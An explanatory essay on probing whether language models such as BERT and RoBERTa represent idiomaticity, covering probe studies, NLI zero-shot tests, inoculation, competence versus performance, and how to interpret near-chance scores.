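Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021), in *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*, probed BERT with 550 idiomatic and 550 literal sentences containing verb-noun expressions. They averaged BERT's final-layer word vectors for each sentence and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units on these averages. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of idiomatic sentences. On a scale where 1 means certainly idiomatic, the probe gave idiomatic test sentences an average score of 0.85 and literal ones 0.17.

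This result is less convincing than it looks, because the probe could have learned which of the 56 expressions in the source dataset are mostly idiomatic. The data were split by sentence, so expressions in the test set also appeared in the training set, and the two classes were balanced overall but not for each expression. There was also no control task, and Hewitt and Liang had found this kind of probe good at memorising.

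Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher then masked words in the test sentences. When they masked the expression, the average scores moved only to 0.79 and 0.24. Masking two other random words had an even smaller effect, so they concluded that the signal is mostly in the expression, with some in the context. But masking the expression shrank the gap between idiomatic and literal sentences only from 0.68 to 0.55, which suggests that much of the signal survives without it. The masking may also be undermined by BERT's pretraining to fill in masked words, since its vectors for the mask may partly restore the missing expression.

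Tan and Jiang (2021), in *Does BERT Understand Idioms?*, ran a stronger test. They used MAGPIE, which has over 50,000 contexts for 1,756 expressions, and kept the expressions in the training and test data separate. The probe received only the vectors for the words of the expression, not the rest of the sentence. They tried it on vectors from every layer of BERT. The percentages and scores below follow from their confusion matrices:

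| BERT layer | Idiomatic uses recognised | Literal uses recognised | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 56.8% | 81.4% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 92.1% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 92.1% | 89.1% | 91.1% | 0.90 |

Always answering "idiomatic" would give an accuracy of 68.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Layer 0 is a control because at that point BERT hasn't yet combined information from different words. The vectors for "spill the beans" are therefore nearly the same in a story about a secret and a story about a kitchen accident. The probe still reached 0.76, about the same as with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The probe must have learned what sorts of expression are usually idiomatic.

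By layer 4, the vectors also reflect the surrounding sentence, and the probe recognised 88% of literal uses, up from 57%. The probe's design and training labels were the same at every layer, so the labels alone can't explain the improvement. BERT's processing of the context must have supplied information about how the sentence uses the expression. This is the best evidence here that a pretrained model separates idiomatic from literal uses before any NLI training.

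A probe's success at identifying idioms doesn't prove that BERT has a concept of idiomaticity. BERT may encode that "beans" in "spill the beans" fits badly with a conversation about secrets, and the probe may have learned from thousands of labels that a bad fit usually means an idiom. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest a similar explanation for their own results. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) also compares GloVe with BERT and finds some idiomatic information in both.

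### Why other studies found idiomaticity missing

Several studies from the same period reached the opposite conclusion. In *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (2021), Garcia, Kramer Vieira and colleagues applied four measures to ELMo, BERT and some of BERT's variants, and concluded that these models don't yet represent idiomaticity accurately. Their test used English and Portuguese noun compounds and paraphrases of them, in sentences that give clues to the meaning and in neutral ones. *Assessing the representations of idiomaticity in vector models* (2021) compares models with 8,725 English and 5,091 Portuguese human judgments of compounds in particular sentences, and finds that the models' representations don't capture idiomaticity as the annotators do. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reached a similar conclusion.

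Garcia and colleagues call their measures probing, but they compare vectors for similarity rather than train a classifier. If a model represents "night owl" well, the vector for that phrase should be closer to the vector for "nocturnal person" than to the one for "night hooter".

This test is harder than Tan and Jiang's for two reasons. First, a trained probe can pick out the few relevant directions in the vectors, while a standard similarity measure combines all of them, including many unrelated to idioms. Second, this test depends on the idiom's meaning, and a model might register that "night owl" isn't about a bird in some sentence without representing what it does mean.

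Tan and Jiang's second experiment supports this explanation, because it used similarity to test the same BERT model that had done so well with a probe. BERT ranked possible paraphrases of an idiom by how close their vectors were to the idiom's. It did significantly better than random ranking, but still poorly. It did no better with ordinary multiword phrases, so idioms alone don't explain the low score.

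Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues found the same contrast in the data that led to the idiom competition. They replaced the expression in each sentence with a correct or incorrect paraphrase and measured how consistently BERT judged the sentences' similarity. After training on ordinary sentence similarity, English BERT's judgments correlated at only 0.22 with the expected ones on the idiom data, compared with about 0.9 for models on standard similarity benchmarks. Training on idiom examples raised BERT's correlation to 0.63.

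Treating each expression, such as "night owl", as a single new word with a random initial vector raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.40. This suggests that the literal meanings of the separate words interfere with BERT's representation of the whole expression, which could explain why a similarity test can fail even when a probe finds useful information.

### Adjectives, nouns and entailment

Idioms aren't the only case where a model fails before training and succeeds after it. Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, tested whether models know how adjectives affect what follows from a phrase. Their dataset, PLANE, divides adjectives into three classes:

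| Class | Phrase | Same noun | Broader noun | Adjective with broader noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | car: follows | vehicle: follows | red vehicle: follows |
| Subsective | small elephant | elephant: follows | animal: follows | small animal: doesn't follow |
| Intensional | fake gun | gun: doesn't follow | weapon: doesn't follow | fake weapon: follows |

The first test gave six pretrained models two solved examples and a third with a blank. The average F1 scores were between 53% and 62%, and they varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. The models often just repeated the answer from the two examples.

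Then they tried models with NLI training. The F1 scores for two versions of RoBERTa, again in percent, were:

| Class | Trained on MNLI | Trained on a larger NLI mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 17.1 | 90.3 |
| Subsective | 24.1 | 58.8 |
| Intensional | 57.4 | 31.1 |
| Average | 32.8 | 60.0 |

The MNLI model was heavily biased towards predicting contradiction and the other model towards predicting entailment, so each did best where the label it predicted most often was usually correct. Neither pattern is much evidence of what RoBERTa learned about adjectives in pretraining.

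It is also strange that a model trained on MNLI would treat "car" as contradicting "red car", because, as Bertolini and colleagues note, the word-overlap shortcut should push it towards entailment. A mix-up of the entailment and contradiction outputs could explain this, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

Finally, they trained BERT-base on PLANE and tested it on adjectives and nouns that were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 85%, and 86% when they used only one column of the table above so that the model could not infer the answer from the form of the question.

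Bertolini and colleagues found a shortcut that probably explains why BERT seemed to have learned a general rule about adjectives. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and these pieces are distributed unevenly across the three classes, so BERT can use them to guess the class of an unfamiliar adjective.

Training also taught BERT the dataset's conventions, which may account for some of its improvement, as with proper nouns in the idiom data. PLANE labels "a small mouse is a small animal" as not following, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "small" alone. Most people would say it is true, and an untrained model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

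### Inoculation

When an NLI model fails on a phenomenon, researchers can train it a little further on examples of that phenomenon and test it again. This method, called inoculation, can help locate the fault. In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) take a sharp rise in the score to mean that the original NLI data didn't cover the phenomenon well enough, but the model could learn it easily. If the score stays low, they conclude that the model itself has a weakness.

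Another study converted datasets for 36 phenomena, from named entities to deductive reasoning, into NLI form. Without further training, the two NLI models from the idiom study gave answers that correlated negatively with the correct ones on most of the phenomena. A model that knew nothing should have a correlation near zero, so this is another result that a mix-up of entailment and contradiction could produce.

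For the inoculation, Chen and Gao used a RoBERTa model trained on four NLI datasets and gave it between 10 and 1,000 examples per answer. It reached high accuracy on about 64% of the phenomena and didn't improve significantly on 25%.

They then checked whether the successes were genuine by using a model that was given only the hypotheses. It also did well on a third of the phenomena, so the inoculated model may have been using cues in the wording there. An idiom test whose hypothesis names the expression could have the same weakness, because a model could learn from the hypothesis alone which kinds of expression are usually idiomatic.

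In another check, they divided each dataset into easy and hard examples, trained on one part and tested on the other. The model generalised in both directions on only 22% of the phenomena. Puns, which also depend on a second meaning, went badly:

| | Tested on easy puns | Tested on hard puns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on easy puns | 92% | 32% |
| Trained on hard puns | 48% | 96% |

Chen and Gao conclude that the model often fits a particular set of examples without learning a general skill. But the way they divided the data exaggerates the problem. They called an example "hard" if a trained model gave the correct answer a low probability, so a similar model trained on easy examples was bound to struggle with hard ones.

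To inoculate RoBERTa-large-MNLI against its failure on idioms, a researcher could turn 10, then 50, then 100 labelled sentences of each kind into NLI pairs, train a fresh copy of the model on each set, and test every copy on unseen expressions. Phelps and colleagues' English results suggest that 100 examples in total could be enough to raise the score well above chance.

The researcher should measure AUC before and after training the model on a few examples. Ten examples may be enough to teach a model to answer yes more or less often, which can greatly raise macro-F1 if the threshold was the problem. If AUC was high before the training, the model could already separate the sentences. If AUC starts near 0.5 and rises quickly, the examples either taught the model something new or brought out something that the original hypothesis couldn't.

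## When a near-chance score is evidence that a concept is absent

Jakhotiya and colleagues went from a null result, meaning a score not reliably above chance, to the absence of a concept. Their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. If the model had a concept of idiomaticity, it would score above chance.
2. It did not score above chance.
3. So it has no concept of idiomaticity.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is plausible, within the error margins of a small test set. The first is true only if every other part of the test works. The full premise is that the model will score above chance if all of these conditions hold: the model has the concept, the hypothesis expresses that concept, training on MNLI left the concept usable, the decision threshold is sensible, the labels match the question, and the model can read the language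 of the sentences. A near-chance score shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one.

### The argument in probabilities

A null result can still be strong evidence that the concept is absent if the other five conditions very probably hold. Suppose each condition independently has a 98% chance of holding, and any one failure is enough to cause a null result. If the concept is present, the test then detects it about 90% of the time, since $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$. If each condition has only an 80% chance of holding, the detection rate drops to 33%.

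Bayes' theorem turns a detection rate $d$ into a probability that the concept is absent. Suppose that presence and absence are equally likely before the test, and that a model without the concept produces a null 95% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times (1-d)} = \frac{0.95}{1.95-d}$$

The middle column of this table follows from the formula. The last column is for a researcher who already had reason to think the concept was 80% likely to be present, perhaps because of probe results.

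| Detection rate | Probability of absence after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With a detection rate of 0.90, a null result raises the probability of absence from 0.50 to 0.90. With a detection rate of 0.30, the probability rises only to 0.58, which is hardly worth reporting. At 0.05, the test returns a null equally often whether or not the model has the concept, so the probability stays at 0.50.

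The 95% matters less. A shortcut such as spotting capital letters could lift a model without the concept above chance more often. If that model produced a null only 70% of the time, the probability of absence after a null would still be 0.88 with a detection rate of 0.90.

### Positive controls

A researcher can estimate the detection rate with positive controls, which are concepts the model is already known to have. The researcher tests each one in the same way as the concept in question and counts how many score reliably above chance. If 18 of 20 do, the estimated detection rate is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.99. Even if the true rate were 0.68, a near-chance score would raise the probability that the concept is absent from 0.50 to 0.75. Three controls are too few, because the interval would start at 0.29 even if all three scored reliably above chance.

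Controls also have to be about as hard to detect as the concept. BART's success with "travel" is only weak evidence that it could detect "idiom", because a sentence about seeing the world has words related to travel. Better controls would be other properties of language, such as whether a sentence is a question, reports somebody's speech or refers to the past.

Names are a convenient control concept in the idiom data because the target expression is often a proper noun. A researcher could first use a probe to confirm that the model's vectors separate names from other uses, then test "In this text, 'gold mine' is a name" on the same sentences with the same decision rule. If the NLI model failed on names too, its failure on idioms would be very weak evidence that it lacks the concept of an idiom.

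BERT, an older model, failed a similar control. It could apparently tell subjects from objects, but it didn't do so in an NLI test, so a researcher can't assume that the detection rate is high.

A researcher could also teach the model the concept before testing it, by training RoBERTa on thousands of labelled idiom sentences and checking that it recognises idioms in new ones. The researcher would then train it on MNLI and run the zero-shot test. If this model also scored 0.50, the test would be unable to detect the concept even in a model that had been taught it. A score above chance would be less conclusive, because a model might store a concept learned from labels in a more accessible form than one learned from ordinary text.

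### Three ways of having a concept

The detection rate depends on what "has the concept" means, and there are at least three possibilities:

| Sense | Example | What a null in the NLI test says about it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The model's vectors for "night owl" differ between idiomatic and literal uses | Little |
| The model uses the information | After "My sister is a night owl, so she", the model finds "stays up late" more likely than "eats mice" | Something, if the NLI answer should depend on it |
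| The information is available on request | The model answers correctly when asked whether "night owl" is an idiom in this sentence | A lot, for this way of asking |

The first sense doesn't imply the second. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network that contributes little to what the network does. The second sense doesn't imply the third either, since people use grammatical rules they can't state.

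A model that has learned each idiom separately could complete hundreds of sentences like the one about the night owl without having a general category of idioms.

The NLI test measures the third sense, and only for one-word requests, although the phrase "no semantically learnt concept" suggests the first or second.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished between competence, which is what a person or animal knows, and performance, which is what they do when prompted to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance, but an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

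Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. So psychologists test what babies know by showing them objects that either rest on a surface or float in mid-air. Babies stare longer at the floating ones, apparently because they expected them to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone takes this as better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak, because the vocal tract, the most obvious alternative explanation, can't account for it.

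Firestone proposes, among other things, putting people under the same constraints as machines. Some image classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently give patterns of noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a few labels on the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

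The idiom test could include a human control. People who know what an idiom is would read the premise "My sister is a night owl" and the hypothesis "idiom", then choose entailment, neutral or contradiction, following the instructions given to MNLI's workers. If most chose neutral, a model's failure to choose entailment would not be evidence that it lacks the concept.

The comparison with people is currently uneven, because the judges who labelled the idiom data had the competition's conventions explained to them, while the NLI models were given one word. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch in a study of deeply nested sentences, where people received instructions, training and feedback and the language models received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

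### A dispute about grammar

The closest parallel to the idiom study is a dispute over whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They found that the models were biased towards answering yes, and concluded that the models failed to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

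Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, repeated the test using sentence probabilities instead of questions. They wrote a counterpart to each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every construction except clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored below chance, at 47.1%.

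They repeated the original question with the exact prompt that the human participants had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 now did better than people, while two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, stayed near chance. So the older models failed when asked about grammar, although the probabilities they assigned to sentences closely tracked grammaticality.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this holds models and people to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time, without a counterpart for comparison. Leivada and colleagues also looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. The best accuracies were 0.60 and 0.58 for the two older models.

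The objection is fair against the claim that these models judge grammar as people do, but it is weaker evidence that they haven't learned the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a single cut-off would work badly even for a model that tracked grammar perfectly. Comparing matched pairs of sentences removes most of the effect of length and word frequency.

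### What task demands do to small models

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods more systematically. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For grammar, they used 735 pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compared the sentences' probabilities directly, then tried three ways of asking the model which sentence was better English.

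Comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the models' answers agreed less with their probabilities as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, however, GPT-3.5 was about 60% accurate with direct comparison and 80% when asked.

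Challenges that come with a task but aren't part of the ability under test are called task demands. Making the numbers in an arithmetic test larger makes the arithmetic harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to do with younger children. They gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of problem in a more and a less demanding form:

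| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
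| Grammar | Say which sentence is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The grammar result is only just significant, and Hu and Frank used a single wording for each question, but the results for some individual models are still informative. The Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above 50% when asked which sentence was more correct, and the gap between the two methods changed little with model size. By the idiom study's reasoning, those scores would prove that the models had no concept of grammaticality.

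BART-large and RoBERTa-large each have fewer than half a billion parameters, which makes them smaller than any model Hu and Frank tested. If the pattern also holds for smaller models, task demands should lower their scores substantially. However, they were trained on hundreds of thousands of NLI examples, whereas Hu and Frank's models had no training in following instructions. BART and RoBERTa had therefore been trained on the task format, though perhaps not on hypotheses about idioms.

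The grammar studies also don't fully apply to idioms. Grammatical sentences are more probable than matched ungrammatical ones, so researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing probabilities instead of prompting it for a judgment. This comparison doesn't work for idiomaticity, because idiomatic and literal sentences are both normal English. Being able to label something an idiom may also be part of having the concept, rather than an extra demand of the test.

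### The case for taking failure at face value

If every failure can be blamed on the wording, the threshold or the training, no result could show that a model lacks a concept. A claim of hidden competence would be untestable and therefore uninformative about the model. Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, rejects all such excuses for language models, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". He argues that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a language model.

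More time can help models that write out their reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf note that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it just by writing a longer chain of thought. BART and RoBERTa, used as NLI classifiers, process each pair once and return three scores, so more time wouldn't help them, but a better hypothesis or threshold might.

A reasonable way to limit excuses for a near-chance score is to require each one to have a testable consequence. For example, if the wording is to blame, some other reasonable wording should work, and if the threshold is to blame, AUC should be high. If the expected result doesn't appear, we can rule out that excuse, and each excuse we rule out raises the detection rate of the remaining tests.

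Firestone gives an example of a failure that he thinks could no longer be explained by anything other than a missing ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, which makes those relations good positive controls. But all nine were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues called this a "fundamental inability" of such networks.

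Later studies found networks that could learn the same-different relation. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, report that certain pretrained transformers learned it and applied it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even the older type of network that Kim and colleagues had used learned the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks to teach it how to learn new ones.

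The original nine networks probably did lack the relation, but it was a mistake to conclude that such networks could never learn it. Similarly, a sound null result for RoBERTa-large-MNLI would not be evidence about larger language models, or even about RoBERTa with different training.

A user may not care whether a model lacks a concept or just fails to use it when asked. For example, an editor who wants software to flag idioms for translators needs a model that does so on request, so a score of 0.50 is reason enough to choose another model. That score isn't enough evidence for somebody who needs to be sure that a model *can't* do something, because a different prompt or a little training might bring out the ability.

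Repeated nulls are stronger evidence that a concept is absent when the tests tend to miss it for unrelated reasons. If each test detects a concept only 30% of the time, five such nulls in a row raise the probability of absence from 0.50 to 0.82, and ten raise it to 0.95. But if all ten tests share the same flaw, such as using "idiom" as the hypothesis, the last nine add almost nothing. The idiom study has two nulls, from models trained on the same NLI data and tested with the same hypothesis. At a 30% detection rate, they give a probability of absence between 0.58, if the two models always fail together, and 0.65, if their failures are independent.

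### From a score back to the pretraining data

Jakhotiya and colleagues ran their check to find out whether pretraining had included idioms. The score is evidence of this only if it depends on how often a concept appears in the pretraining data, and consistently enough that we can infer the frequency from the score.

There is good evidence that a concept's frequency in the pretraining data affects the results of models that connect images and text. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the results of 10 models that matched images with text and 24 that generated images. It counted a concept as present if a word search found it in the caption and an automatic tagger found it in the image.

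Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain took several times as many examples. The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test images, and also in models trained on entirely synthetic images and captions. The researchers also built a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and found accuracies up to 20 points lower than on a standard test.

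This relationship makes inferring a count from a score risky. If accuracy in percentage points is $a + b \log_{10} f$ for a concept that appears $f$ times, an error of $e$ points in the accuracy multiplies the estimated count by $10^{e/b}$. If each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 points, a poor hypothesis that lowers accuracy by 20 points would make the concept look 100 times rarer than it is. Changing one verb in a template has changed NLI models' scores by about that much.

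The trend is also an average over groups of concepts, so individual concepts can be well above or below it. The study mostly covers visible things, such as objects, scenes and activities. For a concept of several words, the caption search matched each word separately, so a photograph of an owl at night could count as "night owl". Idiomaticity would be even harder to count, because it is rarely mentioned in sentences.

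For the idiom study, even the rough estimate from news pages is better evidence of what RoBERTa saw in pretraining than any classification score.

### How researchers treat low scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on evaluating language models is more cautious about failure. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published Millière and Rathkopf's article in 2026. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that failing a test of an ability always means lacking it, and they name three kinds of cause that researchers may overlook:

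- **Task demands**, such as having to answer a question about grammar in a test of grammatical knowledge.
- **Limits on computation**, such as having to answer without writing out any reasoning.
- **Interference inside the model.** In experiments on small networks, a network had learned a general method for a type of addition but still got new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way.

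They treat both success and failure as provisional evidence, and recommend looking inside the model to see which explanation is right. They also complain that researchers readily try to explain away a model's successes but rarely its failures.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes a gap between how well models use language and how well they judge it, which is widest in smaller models. The models often paraphrased or translated the sentences before judging them, and lost the grammatical feature in the process. The paper treats this as a reason to change the prompt, not as proof that the models don't know the grammar.

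Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, addressed the dispute about grammar with a method that uses neither questions nor sentence probabilities. They tested 25 pretrained models, all of which had already beaten chance at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Their simple probe averaged the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then classified new sentences using the difference between the two averages.

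One control against false positives was a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The other used the word just before the error, where the sentence is still grammatical, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". At that word, the probe's accuracy was between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above that of the shuffled-label probe. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe as successful only if its accuracy was significantly higher than the shuffled-label probe's, and by at least 5 points.

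They found that a wide range of models encode grammaticality, and that other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, can't fully explain the result. This answers part of Leivada and colleagues' objection, because the probe classifies one sentence at a time. The result doesn't show that the models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in their answers when prompted.

Requiring models to beat chance on probabilities first helps in interpreting null results. If a probe had found nothing in one of these models, the probe would likely have been at fault, because the model's behaviour already showed some sensitivity to grammar. The idiom study did not include such a check.

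### A procedure for the idiom test

A null result on idioms would carry real weight if a researcher took these steps, in this order:

1. State the claim precisely. For example: "RoBERTa-large-MNLI cannot tell, when asked, whether an English expression is idiomatic in its sentence."
2. Gather enough sentences to show that a score is close to chance. The English training and development sentences together number 3,793, with 193 expressions. Leave proper nouns for the controls.
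3. Write about ten hypotheses that name the expression, before seeing any scores. Give them to people who know what an idiom is, with MNLI's three answers, and drop any hypothesis that these people can't answer correctly.
4. Run about 20 positive controls with the same kind of wording, including the one about names. If fewer than 16 score above chance, improve the test before drawing any conclusion about idioms.
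5. Run the idiom hypotheses and measure AUC.
6. Repeat the test on several training runs and on NLI models trained on other data, so that the failures are less likely to share a cause.
7. Probe RoBERTa for idiomaticity both before and after its NLI training, with labels shuffled within each expression as a control.

The probes help to locate the fault if the idiom hypotheses fail:

| Positive controls | Idiom hypotheses | Probe before NLI training | Probe after NLI training | Best explanation |
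|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fail | Near chance | Any result | Any result | The test doesn't work for properties of language |
| Mostly pass | Near chance | Finds idiomaticity | Finds idiomaticity | The information is there, but the model can't give it on request |
| Mostly pass | Near chance | Finds idiomaticity | Finds nothing | NLI training removed the information or made it harder to read |
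| Mostly pass | Near chance | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | The pretrained model never learned the concept |

Only the last row supports Jakhotiya and colleagues' conclusion, and the probe would need its own positive controls. Their published check covers only the second column, for a single hypothesis. Tan and Jiang used a probe to show that BERT's vectors separate idiomatic from literal uses. This makes the second or third row more likely than the last for RoBERTa too, although it is a different model.

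Testing 30 hypotheses on 3,793 sentences means processing about 114,000 pairs per model, which a single graphics card can do in well under a day. Most of the work would go into finding good controls and labelling sentences for them.
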